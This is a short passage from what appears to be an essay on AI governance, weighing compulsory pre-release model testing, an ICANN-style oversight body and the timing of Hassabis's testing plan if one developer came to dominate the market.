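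A compulsory test before release could still bind a company that dominated the market, provided the company obeyed the courts. Testers now see a model only when its developer agrees, so they would need a legal right to examine it. They would also need enough computing power and expertise of their own, or they would have to rely on the company's AI to help them judge the model.

An ICANN-style body might become more useful if one developer came to dominate AI, because that developer would be the central point of control that Pisanty says AI lacks. But ICANN got its role because the US government chose to hand it over, and a dominant developer would not want to do the same. The body would need to hold something the developer couldn't do without, such as part of the computing power that runs its models, and it would need to have acquired this while the developer still had rivals.

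Timing also matters for Hassabis's plan to make testing compulsory only after a voluntary period has shown that it works. A developer could use that period to get so far ahead that Congress would find it hard to impose the test.
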